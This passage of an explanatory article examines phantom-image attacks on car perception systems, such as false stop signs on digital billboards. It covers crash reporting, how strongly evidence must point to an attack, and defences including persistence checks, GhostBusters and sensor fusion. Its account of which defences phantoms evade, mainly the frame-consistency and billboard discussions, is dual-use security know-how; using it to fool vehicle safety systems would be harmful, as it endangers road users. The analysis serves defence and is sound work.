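| Levels 3 to 5 | The same, and any crash after which a vehicle is towed away | Other crashes with over $1,000 of damage, and some with less |

Under the order, a car counts as involved in a crash if its braking contributed, or allegedly contributed, to another vehicle's collision, even if nothing touched the car. If a Tesla on Autopilot stopped for a phantom, two cars behind it collided with each other and somebody went to hospital, Tesla would have to report the crash. The stop at the McDonald's advertisement would not be reportable, because nothing collided. A crash after emergency braking would not be reportable either if the car's level 2 functions had been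 off for the previous 30 seconds.

When NHTSA asked for comments on renewing its crash-reporting order in 2026, commenters proposed widening it. In *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026), NHTSA left the order unchanged and objected that near-miss reports would add to companies' workload. The agency expects about 3,700 level 2 crash reports a year and plans to make the order a permanent regulation.

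A company can report only what it knows. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that many level 2 systems record little about their own use, and that the manufacturer of a privately owned car may not learn of a crash unless the owner contacts it. The public data give the month of each crash but not the day, so nobody could match a crash to a billboard's schedule. Companies may also ask to keep confidential the written account of the crash, where a false sign would most likely be mentioned.

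### How strong the evidence must be

Because ordinary errors are so common, evidence of an attack has to be much stronger than it might seem. The standard rule for combining the two is

odds of an attack after the evidence = odds before × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of finding this evidence after an attack, divided by the probability of finding it after an ordinary error.

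Suppose, for illustration, that 1 in 100,000 unexplained brakings is an attack. The true proportion is unknown. At that rate, the 25,900 incidents in the Tesla investigation would include 0.26 attacks on average, so most likely none. For an attack to be as probable as an error in a given case, the evidence must be about 100,000 times more likely after an attack than after an error. For a 95% probability of attack, it must be about 1.9 million times more likely.

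A speed trace can't provide strong enough evidence of an attack. An attack could make a car lose 15 mph in two seconds while nobody pressed the brake, but Tesla drivers typically described losing 10 to 20 mph over one to three seconds without an attack. The likelihood ratio for such a trace is therefore close to 1, and the odds of an attack hardly change. An unusual trace would be strong enough only if fewer than 1 in 100,000 ordinary errors produced one like it.

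A saved video clip is much better evidence. Suppose it shows a stop sign in an advertisement just before the car braked. Assume that 90% of surviving clips from attacks would show this. Real advertisements sometimes contain road signs, so assume that 1 in 1,000 clips from ordinary errors would show it too. The likelihood ratio is 0.9 ÷ 0.001 = 900. That raises the odds only to about 1 to 111, so an attack is still improbable.

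Suppose the sign operator's file contains the same stop sign at the same moment, but the version the advertiser approved does not. Assume investigators would find this mismatch in 90% of attacks whose clip shows the stop sign, and in 1 in 1,000 innocent cases with such a clip, perhaps because someone confused two versions of the advertisement. This gives another ratio of 900, so the clip and the files together are 810,000 times more likely after an attack than in an innocent case.

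| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Odds of an attack | Probability of an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the braking | 1 | 1 to 99,999 | 0.001% |
| Speed trace | About 1 | About 1 to 99,999 | About 0.001% |
| Clip showing the sign | 900 | 1 to 111 | 0.9% |
| Clip and altered file | 810,000 | 8.1 to 1 | 89% |

The result depends heavily on the assumptions. If innocent mix-ups between versions were ten times as common, the probability in the last row would fall to about 45%. An investigator could improve on these guesses by asking the operator how often the wrong version has played before.

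### Cause, intent and identity

Investigators who conclude that an incident was an attack are making three findings: that the car reacted to a false image, that somebody displayed the image on purpose, and that a particular person did so. Each finding needs its own evidence, and investigators can be right about one but wrong about another.

To show that the car reacted to a false image, an investigator needs the car's own records of what it detected and why it braked. If those are missing, engineers could test a car with the same software on the advertisement, with and without the false road sign. If investigators miss a phantom that caused the braking, the driver may be accused of braking recklessly, and the maker will leave the weakness in place. If they blame an image that had no effect, the maker may fix the wrong fault and the car may brake again at the next shadow. The display's owner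 may also lose an advertiser.

To show that somebody displayed the image on purpose, investigators need evidence such as an altered file together with unauthorised access to the sign. The image alone is not enough. The 50 in the lottery advertisement was there for an innocent reason, and even a deliberate stop sign might be a designer's joke meant for people and not for cars. If investigators call an ordinary error an attack, the maker can present a defect as somebody else's crime, the driver may have nobody to claim compensation from, and the sign's owner may have to answer for a security failure that never happened. If they call an attack an accident, the owner may keep running a sign that an intruder can still control. In either case, the maker has a problem to fix if its car stops for pictures of stop signs.

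Identifying the attacker is harder still, because an access record usually identifies an account, not the person who used it. Investigators would need evidence linking the two, such as data on the person's own devices or video of them at the projector. A mistake could get an innocent person punished, perhaps an employee of the sign's owner who had legitimate access to the file. It would also leave the real attacker free, and the driver and the maker might seek compensation from the wrong person.

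### Real attacks and missing records

In the abstract of its January 2020 preprint, reproduced in Schneier (2020), *Attacking Driverless Cars with Projected Images*, the Ben-Gurion group wrote that "attacks of this kind have not yet been encountered in the wild". This refers to earlier attacks on car sensors that other researchers had proposed. The group attributes their absence to the risk that an attacker would be identified, and argues that phantoms reduce that risk. The remark therefore doesn't tell us how many phantom attacks had occurred by then, and it can't show what has happened since.

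The regulators' documents on phantom braking do not confirm a real attack either. NHTSA's opening and closing documents in the Tesla case mention no deliberate display, and the research papers describe cars stopping for phantoms only in the researchers' own tests. But NHTSA was investigating a possible defect rather than looking for attackers. Ruling out a confirmed attack by late 2026 would also require checking with police, courts and sign operators.

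Even if no confirmed case existed anywhere, the number of attacks could still be well above zero. Suppose that each attack has a probability q of being recognised and publicly confirmed, independently of the others. The chance that n attacks produce no confirmed case is

(1 − q)ⁿ

The table gives the largest number of attacks for which this chance is still at least 5%.

| Chance of confirming each attack | Attacks that could have gone unconfirmed |
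|---|---|
| 50% | 4 |
| 10% | 28 |
| 1% | 298 |
| 0.1% | 2,994 |

When an attack makes a car stop but causes no crash, the share of attacks that investigators could confirm might be only about 1%. For example, if one in five drivers saved a video, one in five of those suspected the screen, and one in five of those obtained the operator's file in time, investigators could confirm only 0.8% of attacks. The table shows how many attacks could have gone unnoticed, but it is not evidence that any took place.

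The absence of confirmed cases would be stronger evidence that no attack has killed or injured anyone, because police, insurers and lawyers examine crashes with casualties more closely and can demand records from the manufacturer and the sign's owner. It would also be stronger evidence against repeated attacks on a busy road, which could affect dozens of cars of the same model and produce a cluster of complaints about one place.

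## Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence against a brief phantom is a longer persistence check, which requires the car to see an object for a minimum time before acting on it. This also delays the car's response to real obstacles. At 30 m/s (108 km/h), the car travels another 9 m if it waits an extra 0.3 seconds.

Suppose a car at that speed brakes at 6 m/s² and would have stopped just short of a real obstacle 75 m away. With the extra wait it has only 66 m left when it starts to brake, and it hits the obstacle at

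√(30² − 2 × 6 × 66) = √108 ≈ 10.4 m/s (37 km/h)

For any car that could only just have stopped in time,

impact speed = √(2 × deceleration × initial speed × extra delay)

| Extra delay | Impact speed from 50 km/h | Impact speed from 108 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 s | 15 km/h | 22 km/h |
| 0.2 s | 21 km/h | 31 km/h |
| 0.3 s | 25 km/h | 37 km/h |
| 0.5 s | 33 km/h | 48 km/h |

A half-second delay would still not reliably reject the stop sign that appeared for 500 milliseconds in the McDonald's advertisement. Phantoms remain possible with a persistence check, but they have to stay visible for longer, which gives drivers and witnesses more time to notice them.

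The delay does much less harm with signs than with pedestrians, because a driver can usually see a stop sign from far away. A car at 50 km/h needs 32 m to stop comfortably at 3 m/s². If the software watched the sign for a full second first, the car would need 46 m, and the sign is often visible from that distance. If a parked lorry hid the sign until the car was 40 m away, the car would have to brake somewhat harder after the one-second delay, at 3.7 m/s². A designer could therefore make the software watch signs for longer than pedestrians before it brakes. This would address the billboard test but not the pedestrian projected onto the road.

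A fatal crash in 2018 shows the danger of delaying braking to guard against false alarms. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), an automated Uber test vehicle killed a 49-year-old woman who was crossing a road in Tempe, Arizona. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* describes a feature called "action suppression", which Uber's engineers had added to prevent extreme manoeuvres after false alarms. It held back planned braking for one second while the car alerted its safety driver, who began to brake only after the impact. Braking at 6 m/s² for that second would have reduced the car's speed by up to 22 km/h. This might not have prevented the collision, but it could have made it less severe.

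### Slowing gently while the software makes up its mind

The car can brake partially while it checks whether the object is real. If the motorway car braked at 3 m/s² during the extra 0.3 seconds and then at 6 m/s², it would hit the obstacle at 26 km/h instead of 37. If the object turned out to be a phantom, the car would have lost only 3 km/h, and a following driver with a 1.5-second reaction time would lose less than 1.5 m of the gap.

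In *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks*, Ganiuly and colleagues added three safeguards to their simulated car without changing its object-detection software.

| Safeguard | Reported result |
|---|---|
| Wait for three consecutive frames before emergency braking | 63.7% fewer false emergency stops |
| Limit how fast the braking command can change | Braking oscillations eliminated in 78.5% of affected runs |
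| Slow down when perception becomes unstable | Highway collisions after a vehicle vanished from perception fell from 27.3% to 9.4% of runs |
| All three together | 68.9% fewer collisions and 54.1% fewer false emergency stops |

If the 63.7% reduction applies to the highway runs, where 41.8% of false obstacles had caused hard braking, about 15% would still cause it with the persistence check. The remaining phantoms presumably lasted three frames or more. Ganiuly and colleagues don't explain why the full set of safeguards prevented a smaller share of false stops than the persistence check alone. The two figures may cover different scenarios, or the other safeguards may have caused extra braking.

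The cautious slowing increased average travel time by 6.8%, or about four minutes on an hour's drive, although the simulation inserted errors far more often than a real car would meet them. Delayed braking for real hazards is a more important drawback of these defences. Ganiuly and colleagues show the benefit of the persistence check, but they do not report how much later the car braked for real hazards when it had to wait for three frames. The slowing also reduced collisions with real vehicles that had vanished from perception, but the experiment did not test how gently a car could respond to a false stop sign.

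*Temporal Misalignment Attacks against Multimodal Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2025), which deals with sensor data that arrive out of step, also recommends that a car slow down or leave a larger gap when confidence is low. But a detector can assign high confidence to a clear picture of a stop sign, so a phantom might never trigger this response.

### Looking for inconsistency over time

Many proposed defences look for errors that change from frame to frame. *Detection of Adversarial Physical Attacks in Time-Series Image Data* (Kaur, Kantaros and colleagues, 2023) combines a detector of manipulated images with a majority vote over several frames, and notes that driving software commonly uses such votes. A vote tolerates an occasional missed frame better than a rule that requires an unbroken run, but it takes about as long. To outvote a phantom that fills 15 frames, the software would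 have to consider at least 30 frames, and a real object would have to appear in 16 of them, or for about half a second, to get a majority.

A half-second phantom is also consistent while it lasts. The classifier in *AD²* receives images from three overlapping cameras at two successive moments and learns how those images normally match. If it compared every pair of neighbouring frames, a 15-frame phantom would appear or disappear in only two of the pairs. The phantom would be present in both frames of the 14 pairs between, and any overlapping cameras with the billboard in view would all show it.

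Recent tests of other attacks point to the same weakness. *AdvSerial* (2026) tested patterns that hide pedestrians and found that a detector that combines information over time filtered out inconsistent disturbances but not consistent ones. *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures* (2026) found that attacks on driving models that combine vision and language caused errors lasting 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average. It concludes that a rule requiring agreement over three to five frames would fail. *FlyTrap* (2025) showed with camera-based target tracking that an attacker who knows about a consistency check can also design an attack to get past it.

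An older lidar defence makes better use of changes over time to check whether motion is physically plausible. *Temporal Consistency Checks to Detect LiDAR Spoofing Attacks on Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2021) compares where objects are detected with where their earlier motion suggests they should be. It reports a 98% success rate in detecting false cars, at 41 checks a second, but leaves attacks that continue over successive frames to future work.

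A phantom sign may be most suspicious when it first appears. A real stop sign normally enters the image when it is small and distant, then grows as the car approaches. A car could therefore give less weight to a sign that suddenly appears at close range, unless something had been blocking the view. Applying the same rule to pedestrians would be dangerous, because they do step out from behind parked vans.

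The software could also require the car to see the sign again before it finishes a stop, instead of relying on its memory of the sign. The hamburger that replaced the phantom would then count as evidence against the sign. But the memory also protects against attacks that hide real signs. According to *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, some of these attacks had apparent success rates of 50% to 90% but succeeded no more than 6.6% of the time against a system with this memory. Weakening the memory to get rid of false signs would give up some of that protection.

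### GhostBusters: judging whether a sign is real

The Ben-Gurion team's own defence, GhostBusters, is designed to recognise a picture as a picture, as a person would. It uses only the camera image and checks each sign after the ordinary detector has found it.

1. The software cuts the sign and its surroundings out of the frame.
2. A context network receives the surroundings with the sign masked out, and judges whether a sign belongs there. A pole beside the road is plausible, and the sky is not.
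3. A surface network examines the sign in full colour for textures such as bricks or leaves showing through it.
4. A light network receives only the brightness of each point. A projected sign often emits more light than a real one reflects.
5. A depth network receives the optical flow, a map of how each part of the picture moved between frames. Near objects move across the image faster than distant ones, so the flow gives a rough idea of the scene's shape.
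6. A fifth network combines the four and decides whether the sign is real. It receives their internal activations rather than four simple votes, so it has more detail to work with.

The GhostBusters networks have about a million parameters in total, which is small for image recognition, and took 1.2 milliseconds per sign on a desktop graphics card. Nassi and colleagues report that GhostBusters caught 99.4% of phantoms in their test set without mistaking any real sign for a phantom. A single network trained on the same task caught 97.6% at the same false-alarm rate, so it missed four times as many. Across seven sign detectors, GhostBusters cut the phantoms' average success rate from about 90% to under 1%.

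The team also attacked GhostBusters with eight methods that used full knowledge of its networks. The combined system was harder to fool than its parts, with accuracy more than 50% higher on average than that of any single network. An attacker might fool the surface network by projecting onto a smooth wall, for example, but the wall could still be a strange place for a sign, which another network could detect. The comparison doesn't show that the system was safe against all eight methods.

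#### What the test images leave out

The researchers collected images of real signs by driving around a city at night, and images of phantoms by driving past projections on nine surfaces. They used 80% of the images for training and the rest for testing. If they divided individual frames at random, nearly identical images from the same drive could have ended up in both sets. The test would then show how well GhostBusters recognises those nine surfaces, and it might do worse on a new one.

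The published test does not include the kind of screen that stopped the Model X. Some of the clues that give away a projection would be weaker on a digital billboard, especially by day:

| Network | Clue from a projection at night | On a billboard in daylight |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The sign is on a wall or in a tree | The sign is inside an advertisement, a setting missing from the training images |
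| Surface | Bricks or leaves distort the picture | The screen is smooth |
| Light | The sign is unusually bright | Sunlight brightens real signs, and many screens adjust to their surroundings |
| Depth | The sign moves with the wall behind it | The sign moves with the screen around it |

Context seems the most promising of the four, because a stop sign rarely appears beside a hamburger. But the team trained the context network on ordinary road scenes, with and without signs, so adding examples of road signs in advertisements would probably help.

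The depth network also needs motion. Optical flow is almost absent when the car is stationary, and a distant sign straight ahead produces almost none when the car is moving slowly. Even when available, flow helps less with signs than with pedestrians, because real signs are as flat as fake ones.

The absence of false alarms is less reassuring than it sounds. A false alarm here means that GhostBusters rejects a real sign, so a car that trusted it could drive through a stop sign. The test set had 5,108 images, real and fake together. Even if all of them had shown real signs and had been independent, zero errors would be compatible with a true error rate of up to

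3 ÷ 5,108 ≈ 0.06%

with 95% confidence. At that rate, a million checks of real signs would produce almost 600 wrong rejections. To show that the rate was below one in a million, the team would need about three million independent real signs without a mistake. The researchers also adjusted the decision threshold to make the number of false alarms zero. If they did this on the test images themselves, the zero was partly a choice.

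These errors might matter less in a moving car, which captures each real sign in many frames and can tolerate one wrong decision. But if GhostBusters rejects a sign because it is unusually bright or oddly placed, it will probably reject it in the next frame too.

### Second opinions from radar, maps and other cars

Suppose that a camera detects 99% of real pedestrians, a radar detects 90%, and their failures are independent. These figures are only illustrative. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a pedestrian, it misses one in 1,000. If it brakes only when both agree, it misses 109 in 1,000:

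1 − 0.99 × 0.90 = 0.109

The stricter rule rejects most projected pedestrians, which return no radar echo, but it misses about a hundred times as many real pedestrians. A compromise is to let a camera detection alone trigger a warning and gentle braking, but to brake fully only if the radar also detects the pedestrian or the camera detection persists.

*Exorcising ''Wraith''* (2023), a defence against false lidar objects, acknowledges that any such filter will also remove a small share of real ones. It argues that the car's tracker reduces the harm by keeping an established object after one missed detection. The tracker gives less protection to new objects. If a filter wrongly removes 1% of detections at random, and the tracker needs six in a row, about 6% of real pedestrians will lose at least one of their first six detections. The tracker must then restart its count, which delays tracking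 of the pedestrian by up to 0.2 seconds.

A filter can reduce this risk by requiring several kinds of evidence before it removes anything. *MirrorGuard* removes a suspected mirror image from lidar data only after testing properties such as its persistence and whether it fits within the outline of a reflecting surface. The researchers ran ten simulated drives with the phantom made brighter to evade one of the tests. The protected car never stopped, and the filter removed 98.6% of the false laser returns. They also placed a real car, as dark as the phantom, beside it, and the filter kept all the real car's returns when the two were at least 3 m apart. Every phantom filter needs this kind of test, because the number of phantoms it rejects does not measure whether it also deletes real pedestrians.

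*Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) notes that only the camera can read signs and see the colour of traffic lights. Its defence compares two vision models, one that draws boxes around objects and one that traces their outlines. This can expose a pattern designed to fool one model, but an ordinary picture of a stop sign would probably fool both.

A car can use a map to check for false signs. A stop sign is doubtful, for example, if the map shows no junction within 200 m of it. But Guo and colleagues point out that detailed maps are expensive to make and keep up to date, don't cover every road, and may not show temporary signs at roadworks or special events. A car that ignored every sign missing from its map would also ignore the stop sign at a new building site, where workers may be standing in the road. When a sign isn't on the map, it would be safer for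 the software to look for longer than to ignore the sign.

Other vehicles can help too, but their reports quickly go out of date. If ten cars have passed a place without detecting a stop sign, there is good reason to doubt one detected there by an eleventh. But those earlier reports can't show whether a pedestrian has just stepped off the kerb. Shared data can also spread errors, as when a car that misreads a billboard warns the cars behind it, or when an attacker sends the false vehicle positions described in *From Stealthy Data Fabrication to Unsafe Driving*.

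### Repairing the image before anyone reads it

Attacks that interfere with the camera's exposures leave traces that a billboard phantom does not, so the camera is a good place to stop these attacks. Domeke and colleagues, who developed the FLASH attack, tested a filter that compares the brightness of each exposure with a reference and discards any exposure that looks wrong before the camera merges the rest.

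In 756 simulated night scenes, the filter found the corrupted exposure every time and rejected none of the clean ones. The median error in the brightness of the final image fell from 60.5% to 12.6%. The test favoured the defence, because the filter could discard only one of the three exposures and the researchers corrupted only one, the longest. A real pulsed lamp might disturb two, and an ordinary change in the light, such as a car entering a tunnel, could look like an attack. The prototype also delayed each image by 109 milliseconds, during which a car at 30 m/s travels more than 3 m. Faster code would presumably shorten the delay. Manufacturers would have to build the filter into the camera, because most cameras do not give other software access to their separate exposures.

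GhostBuster, which is separate from the similarly named Ben-Gurion system, defends against GhostStripe's coloured stripes. It searches an image of a sign for horizontal boundaries where the colour changes across a whole row. If it finds enough of them, a second network redraws the sign without the stripes and passes the result to the sign reader.

On real road images, the stripe search caught 95.9% of the altered signs and raised a false alarm for 1.5% of normal ones. Guo and colleagues also tried a neural network in its place, which caught every altered sign in a set of synthetic images but only 73.8% in real road images. GhostBusters may also do worse on unfamiliar images, since its test images came from the same collections as its training images.

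The repair was less successful than the detection. After repair, the sign reader correctly identified 70.8% of the signs it had previously misread. On complete drives past the sign, the share of misread frames fell below 20% in only about half the trials, and errors disappeared in 5.8% of them. Detection and repair together took 24.4 milliseconds on a computer commonly used in automated vehicles. That fits between frames at 30 frames a second but leaves little time for other work on the same processor.

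False alarms did little harm in this design, because the reader still recognised every normal sign after an unnecessary repair. A defence that repairs a suspicious image can tolerate more mistakes than one that discards it. Repair does not work against a phantom, though, because the image has no hidden real sign to recover.

A camera with a global shutter, which exposes all rows at once, would prevent the stripes. Guo and colleagues also mention exposing the rows in a random order. Both require different hardware, so they would mainly protect new cars. A second camera with different timing could also help, but some systems rely mainly on one camera and use others as backup.

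Feldman and colleagues worked on the opposite problem, in which detectors miss real vehicles because of flashing emergency lights. Their system, Caracetamol, removes the glare from a copy of the image, runs a specially trained detector on it, and combines the results with those of the original detector. With two of the detectors they tested, it raised the average confidence for cars by 0.20 and the lowest confidence by 0.33. It processed 30 to 50 frames a second. Caracetamol keeps every original detection to avoid dropping a real car, so it would also keep every phantom. A car with both Caracetamol and GhostBusters would need a rule for which one to follow when a new object appears in the glare.

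### Saving evidence as a defence

If a car saved its camera frames and detections whenever it braked suddenly without explanation, the manufacturer could find out what had fooled the software and correct it before other cars made the same mistake. This would not prevent the first incident at a given billboard, but it could prevent later ones. The records might also discourage attackers, who now benefit because most stops without a crash leave no images.

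The car first needs a way to recognise unexplained braking. The software could use two signs, the early disappearance of the object that triggered the braking and the driver pressing the accelerator to cancel it. The driver's action is valuable evidence because a person has looked at the road and judged it to be clear. The software would also record cases in which the driver was wrong, which engineers would want to see too.

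Detections take up little room. If each one needs 50 bytes and a frame contains 100, a car running at 30 frames a second produces 150 kilobytes a second, or about 2 megabytes in 14 seconds. Raw images from one camera take 93 megabytes a second. A car could therefore save the detections for every hard stop and the raw frames only for suspicious ones. Saving one second of frames from one camera each week would fill 4.8 gigabytes a year, which is manageable in a single car. Uploading them from all 695,000 cars in NHTSA's Tesla investigation would produce about 3.4 million gigabytes a year, so the frames are better kept in the car until someone needs them.

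The loss of privacy is harder to measure. Saved frames would show pedestrians' faces, number plates and perhaps the driver's home street, and the people outside the car have not agreed to be recorded. Saving only the part of the image around the detected sign would protect most of them, but it would also cut out the rest of the advertisement, such as the hamburger, which shows that the sign was part of it. The saved area should therefore include the whole screen or wall. Encrypting the frames and deleting them automatically after about a month would limit misuse and still give the owner time to report the event.

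Drivers may also worry that the recording could be used against them, since a record that shows a phantom would also show whether the car was speeding. Owners with something to hide might switch the recording off if they were allowed to, while compulsory recording would leave them unable to stop the car from recording evidence against them. Rules that allow the saved frames to be used only for investigating the braking would reduce this conflict, although courts might still demand the frames after a serious crash.

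### What the standards require

International standards treat the problem differently depending on whether someone caused it on purpose. ISO 21448 covers the safety of the intended functionality, meaning hazards that arise when nothing has broken but the system's abilities fall short. A car that stops for a picture of a stop sign in an ordinary advertisement fits this description. The standard excludes cybersecurity threats, so it doesn't cover the same picture if an attacker put it there.

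ISO/SAE 21434 covers deliberate attacks. It sets out how manufacturers should analyse threats and manage risks from a vehicle's design to the end of its support, but it does not prescribe particular technologies. UN Regulation 155 makes much of this a condition for selling cars in the countries that apply it, including those of the EU but not the United States. The manufacturer must run an approved cybersecurity management system, and the vehicle must have measures to detect attacks and provide data for analysing them afterwards.

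None of the three requires a car to check that a sign stays in view for a minimum time, or requires a test with phantoms. Much depends on whether the manufacturer counts a picture in front of the camera as an attack on the car. Tesla's bug bounty programme excludes such pictures, though a company can exclude something from its rewards and still consider it in its risk analysis. If the manufacturer counts them, the requirement for forensic data in Regulation 155 is an argument for saving camera frames after an unexplained stop, because a log of network traffic would not show a stop sign on a billboard.
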